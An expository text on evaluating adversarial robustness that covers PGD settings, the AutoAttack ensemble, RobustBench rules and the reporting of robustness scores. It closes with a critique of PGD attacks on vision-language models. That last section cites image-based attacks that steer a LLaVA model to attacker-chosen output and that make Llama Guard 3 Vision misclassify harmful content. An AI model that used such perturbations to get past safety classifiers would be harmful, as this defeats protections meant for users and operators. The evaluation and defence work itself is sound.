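PGD has few settings. Once the threat model fixes the norm and the budget, the evaluator chooses a step size, a number of steps, a starting point and a loss. PGD is also easy to adapt because the loop stays the same. The evaluator changes the projection for a new norm, averages gradients for a randomised defence, and approximates the backward pass for a defence with a non-differentiable part.

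The same PGD code can generate training examples and test the finished network, and Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective gave researchers a reason to use it for both. Their conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order adversary strengthened the case for using PGD.

Software libraries let users run PGD without implementing it themselves. The best known are Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Users can attack the networks in RobustBench with any library, and its installation guide gives Foolbox as an example.

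Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD functions in all three libraries don't check for success during the run, so they complete every step even if an early one fools the network. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, three steps were enough for the typical image. The extra steps waste computation, and they can weaken the attack if the code returns only the last point, a mistake Pintor and colleagues found in four libraries.

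In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, to prevent weak evaluations. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, summarise three of their principles:

- State the threat model, including the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.
- Use adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs specifically to overcome the defence.
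- Test with both white-box and black-box attacks.

The guidelines also warn against gradient masking, too few steps, unsuitable step sizes and the wrong loss. Doldo and colleagues cite them as advising at least 1,000 steps, which makes evaluation computationally expensive. Running 1,000 steps on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes up to 50 million gradients, about as many as 40 training passes through the 1.28 million training images.

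### Why a fixed PGD test was not enough

Evaluators who follow the guidelines must still find the right settings for each defence. Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness, because no available procedure worked without tuning. They blamed the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss of the usual PGD test, and the habit of using only PGD or weaker versions of it.

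Testing a network only with PGD and its weaker versions is risky because these attacks all follow the same gradient, so they may all fail on the same images, however many steps they take.

Incentives make this worse, because researchers who propose a defence have little reason to search for attack settings that break it and can honestly report results from the standard 20 steps. A procedure with no settings to choose removes their discretion, at least over the test itself.

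### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that fail in different ways:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** takes 100 steps in a single run, without a target class.
- **APGD with the targeted DLR loss** takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of the same nine classes, with 100 steps per class.
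- **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries to the network, changes the image at random and uses no gradients.

The nine classes are the wrong ones with the highest scores on the clean image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

The targeted DLR loss for a target class t is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2),

where z_π₁, z_π₃ and z_π₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The original denominator, z_π₁ − z_π₃, would cause trouble here. If the network is still correct and the target has the third-highest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal. The loss would then stay at −1 and have no gradient. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this.

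FAB works with distance instead of loss. Let m = z_y − z_t be the lead of the correct class over the target. FAB replaces m with its linear approximation and looks for the smallest change that brings it to zero. By the argument behind FGSM, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can lower the linear approximation by at most ε‖∇ₓm‖₁, so the size needed is

m / ‖∇ₓm‖₁.

FAB recomputes this as it moves and succeeds if it finds an adversarial example within the budget. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies both m and its gradient by the same constant, so the distance doesn't change. This makes FAB less sensitive to the scale of the logits than attacks that use cross-entropy.

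AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Testing such an image takes about 1,900 gradient steps and up to 5,000 further evaluations of the network, compared with 20 gradient steps for PGD-20. Croce and Hein put the total at about the average amount of computation in the original tests, so not all of those tests used too little computation, and many used the wrong attack.

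### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran the ensemble with identical settings on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under the ensemble was lower than the papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the reported accuracy was 0.03 points lower than the ensemble's result, and the original evaluation had used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

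The table compares some CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. Two rows show defences by Wang and Zhang (2019) and Zhang and Xu (2020), which had reported some of the highest accuracies.

| Network | Published accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Carmon2019 | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Mądry's | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
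| Hidden-space restriction | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |

The first two networks seemed about 20 points more robust than Mądry's by published accuracy, but they are 8 and 17 points less robust under AutoAttack, so a reader comparing the published figures would have chosen the less robust defences.

APGD with cross-entropy, the component closest to an ordinary PGD test, found lower robust accuracy than the published evaluation on only 21 of the 49 networks. APGD with the targeted DLR loss did so on 45, FAB on 39 and Square Attack on 17. An adaptive step size alone would therefore have revealed fewer than half of the overestimates, and the loss and the choice of target classes mattered more.

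No component was reliable alone. The targeted DLR attack always came within 12 points of the best attack on the same network, but FAB fell as much as 59 points short, Square Attack 70, and APGD with cross-entropy 89. Square Attack was weak on CIFAR-10 but beat the published evaluation on all nine MNIST networks.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and dropped FAB, because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness undoes them. In all nine evaluations, accuracy fell below the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven. One network's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

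AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The most resistant MNIST network in the study had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so at most 0.64% of the test images were vulnerable but withstood the attack. That network was trained to be easy to verify, so the bound may be looser for others.

### RobustBench and its rules

A standard test lets researchers rank defences from different papers. *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, and its 2021 paper reports evaluations of more than 120 networks, over 80 of which anyone can download. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking uses untargeted attacks with ε = 8/255. The ranking lists accuracy on unaltered images next to robust accuracy and notes whether training used extra data.

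The benchmark generally excludes three kinds of network:

- those whose input gradients are zero almost everywhere
- those with random computations
- those that run an optimisation loop to classify an image

These exclusions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients described by Athalye and colleagues. The excluded networks may be robust, but a fixed gradient attack is a poor test of whether they are. The rules therefore make the ranking more reliable by narrowing what it covers, and a randomised defence needs a separate evaluation.

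Researchers can also optimise against a public test, so a new defence could resist the four attacks in AutoAttack without resisting others. The ranking's organisers therefore accept results from outside attacks designed for a particular defence, especially when AutoAttack issues a warning that its estimate may be too high. As *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes, the ranking gives both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each defence. The second figure is the one to use when they differ.

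Networks have become considerably more robust since AutoAttack appeared. The only ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested under ℓ∞ at ε = 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 27.6%. Two networks that Doldo and colleagues took from RobustBench in 2025, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, had robust accuracies of 59.3% and 58.2% under PGD at the same ε.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues objected in 2020 that no fixed attack can replace one adapted to the defence. A fixed attack assumes, for example, that the network's gradient is useful or that the ranking of its logits is meaningful, and a defence can violate any of these assumptions. An adaptive attacker studies how the defence works and changes the loss, the gradient or the starting point to counter it.

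AutoAttack, for example, reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.50%, mostly through Square Attack, while Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack reduced it to 9%. Their test used only 100 images, so the standard error is about three points, but the gap is still too large to attribute to chance.

A fixed test makes defences easier to compare. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill and effort, so two defences that both score 50% under adaptive attacks may have been tested very differently. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several published defences had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks, and that better ones could still break many of them. Adapting the attack is still sound advice, but it doesn't guarantee a good evaluation.

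The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack, and RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks. Low robust accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to show that a defence is not robust, but even when accuracy is high, an attack designed for that defence might lower it further.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* automates part of the search by building an ensemble from a pool of existing attacks. This can produce a better combination than choosing by hand, but it can't create attacks that aren't in the pool.

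### What PGD alone misses

On networks that have already passed a strong test, plain PGD gives accuracy figures fairly close to those from the full ensemble. Doldo and colleagues tested 12 RobustBench networks. Accuracy under PGD was within 1 percentage point of RobustBench's figure on four of the five ImageNet networks, within 3 points on the three CIFAR-10 networks and within 7 points on the four CIFAR-100 networks.

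A gap of a few percentage points can still mean many missed examples. Carmon2019's accuracy was 62.01% under PGD and 59.53% under AutoAttack, a difference of 248 test images. AutoAttack broke 3,016 of the images that the network had classified correctly, so PGD missed about 8% of the images known to be vulnerable.

Doldo and colleagues suggest that fixed-step PGD may give tighter estimates on data with more dimensions, since the gaps were smallest on ImageNet. But they also used half the perturbation budget on ImageNet (4/255 instead of 8/255), and the loss is closer to linear over a smaller box. Croce and Hein's results also fit the suggestion poorly. On their ImageNet network, accuracy was 31.0% under APGD with cross-entropy and 27.6% under AutoAttack, a larger gap than on most of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

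Sampling could also explain part of a one-point gap on ImageNet if the two accuracies come from different sets of images. With 5,000 images and an accuracy near 55%, the standard error is 0.7 points.

Networks on RobustBench are also a favourable sample, because their robustness had already survived AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 include defences that hadn't faced such a test:

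| Gap between APGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 4.1 points | 16 |
| 7.9 to 8.7 points | 2 |
| 13.6 to 89.5 points | 7 |

On most networks the gap is small, but on more than a quarter of them a single cross-entropy attack greatly overestimates robustness. Someone testing a new defence doesn't know in advance which group the defence belongs to. PGD is therefore a good first test, since low accuracy under it shows that the defence fails, but high accuracy needs to be confirmed with other attacks.

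### How to read a PGD score

The label "PGD-20" gives only the number of steps. To interpret or reproduce a PGD-20 score, a reader also needs the norm, the budget ε, the step size α, the starting point, the number of restarts, the loss and the test images.

Two papers may both report PGD-20 results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but use different step sizes. If one uses steps of 2/255, its 20 steps add up to 40/255, five times the budget. If the other uses steps of 0.4/255, they add up to 8/255, so a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. The same network will usually have higher accuracy under the attack with shorter steps.

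The loss can matter even more. On an MNIST network by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy under APGD was 99.10% with the cross-entropy loss and 94.16% with the targeted DLR loss. Whether the attack is targeted also affects the result. On a 2020 CIFAR-10 network by Kim and Wang, accuracy was 48.41% after five untargeted runs with the DLR loss and 35.93% after nine targeted runs.

Small differences in the budget can matter as well. Some papers use ε = 0.031 and others 8/255, which is 0.0314, a difference of about a tenth of a pixel level (1/255). Mądry's CIFAR-10 network loses about 43 points of accuracy over eight levels, or 5.4 per level, so a tenth of a level could change its score by about half a point, which is as large as some reported improvements. The scale of the pixels matters too, because ε = 0.03 is a much smaller change on images rescaled to a standard deviation of 0.5 than on images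 rescaled to 0.1.

The number of test images limits how precise a score can be. For n randomly chosen images and a measured accuracy p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 5 for 100. A two-point difference between two networks is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust if each was tested on a different sample of 100 images. Testing both networks on the same images reduces the error in the difference, because some images are hard for both.

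Papers also differ in which images they count. Robust accuracy counts an image that the network misclassifies without any attack as a failure, but an attack's success rate often excludes such images. Carmon2019 classifies 89.69% of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 59.53%. The attack therefore succeeds on 33.6% of the correctly classified images and fails on the other 66.4%. A reader who compared the 66.4% with another network's robust accuracy would overrate Carmon2019 by almost seven points.

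A complete report of a result might read, "We tested the network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255. For each image, we ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss from five uniform random starts, taking 100 steps of size 2/255 each time. We counted an image as broken if any step of any run fooled the network. Accuracy was 85.0% without the attack and 50.0% with it." Reporting results at several budgets is also useful, since two networks can be equally robust at one budget but differ greatly at a larger one.

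### PGD on vision-language models

Researchers now use PGD as a baseline for many systems other than image classifiers. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, are a natural target because their image input is continuous. An attacker can leave the question unchanged and run PGD on the pixels, without having to round the result to discrete tokens.

Fox and colleagues tested two open models in this way, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs with human answers. An answer counted as correct if it matched one of the human answers, or if either text contained the other. The attack had white-box access and an ℓ∞ budget that ranged from 2/255 to 255/255, with five steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

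| ε | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

(For the last run, Llama's accuracy without an attack was 41.6%.)

Fox and colleagues conclude that both models are vulnerable through their image input, and that Llama is more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell by at most 10.4 points while LLaVA's fell by 36. The first conclusion is reasonable, since even a weak attack can prove that adversarial examples exist, and accuracy fell by about seven points on both models at the smallest budget.

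The attack was too weak to support the second conclusion. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. An attacker with the larger budget could have reused the images from the smaller one, keeping accuracy to at most 32.4%. The stability that Fox and colleagues describe under stronger perturbations is therefore at least partly a failure of the attack.

LLaVA's result at 255/255 is also suspicious. At that budget, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, yet the model answered more than half of the questions correctly. Accuracy need not fall to zero, because the model can guess many answers from the question alone and the scoring is lenient. But an attacker who can choose any image should be able to mislead the model on many of those guessable questions too.

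Several features of the set-up may have weakened the attack. At ε = 2/255, five steps of ε/4 total only 1.25ε, which leaves little room to change direction. Fox and colleagues ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, where small gradients round to zero more easily. Their loss formula contains the image and the question but no correct answer, so it's unclear how directly the attack pushed the models away from correct answers. They didn't try restarts, other losses or AutoAttack, and they acknowledge that computation limited their search for good settings.

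Llama's low score without an attack also complicates the comparison between the models. It scored 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta reported on the full data set, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompts or image processing caused the gap. Measuring the drop in percentage points also favours a model that starts low. At 8/255, Llama lost 9.8 of its 42.8 points, or 23%, while LLaVA lost 8.4 of its 87.4, or 10%, so Llama was less robust by relative drop at that budget.

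Fox and colleagues cite earlier attacks that suggest PGD can do much more. *Image Hijacks* (2023) used a targeted version on another LLaVA model, with budgets between 1/255 and 64/255, and made it produce the attacker's chosen behaviour more than 80% of the time. When Meta tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens conversations for harmful content, PGD at 8/255 raised the model's misclassification rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%. These tasks differ from answering questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

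Fox and colleagues could have added a useful control at the largest budget by replacing every photograph with a blank image, or with a photograph from another question, and measuring accuracy again. If either replacement had reduced LLaVA's accuracy to below 51.4%, PGD would have been less effective than an attack that needs no gradients.
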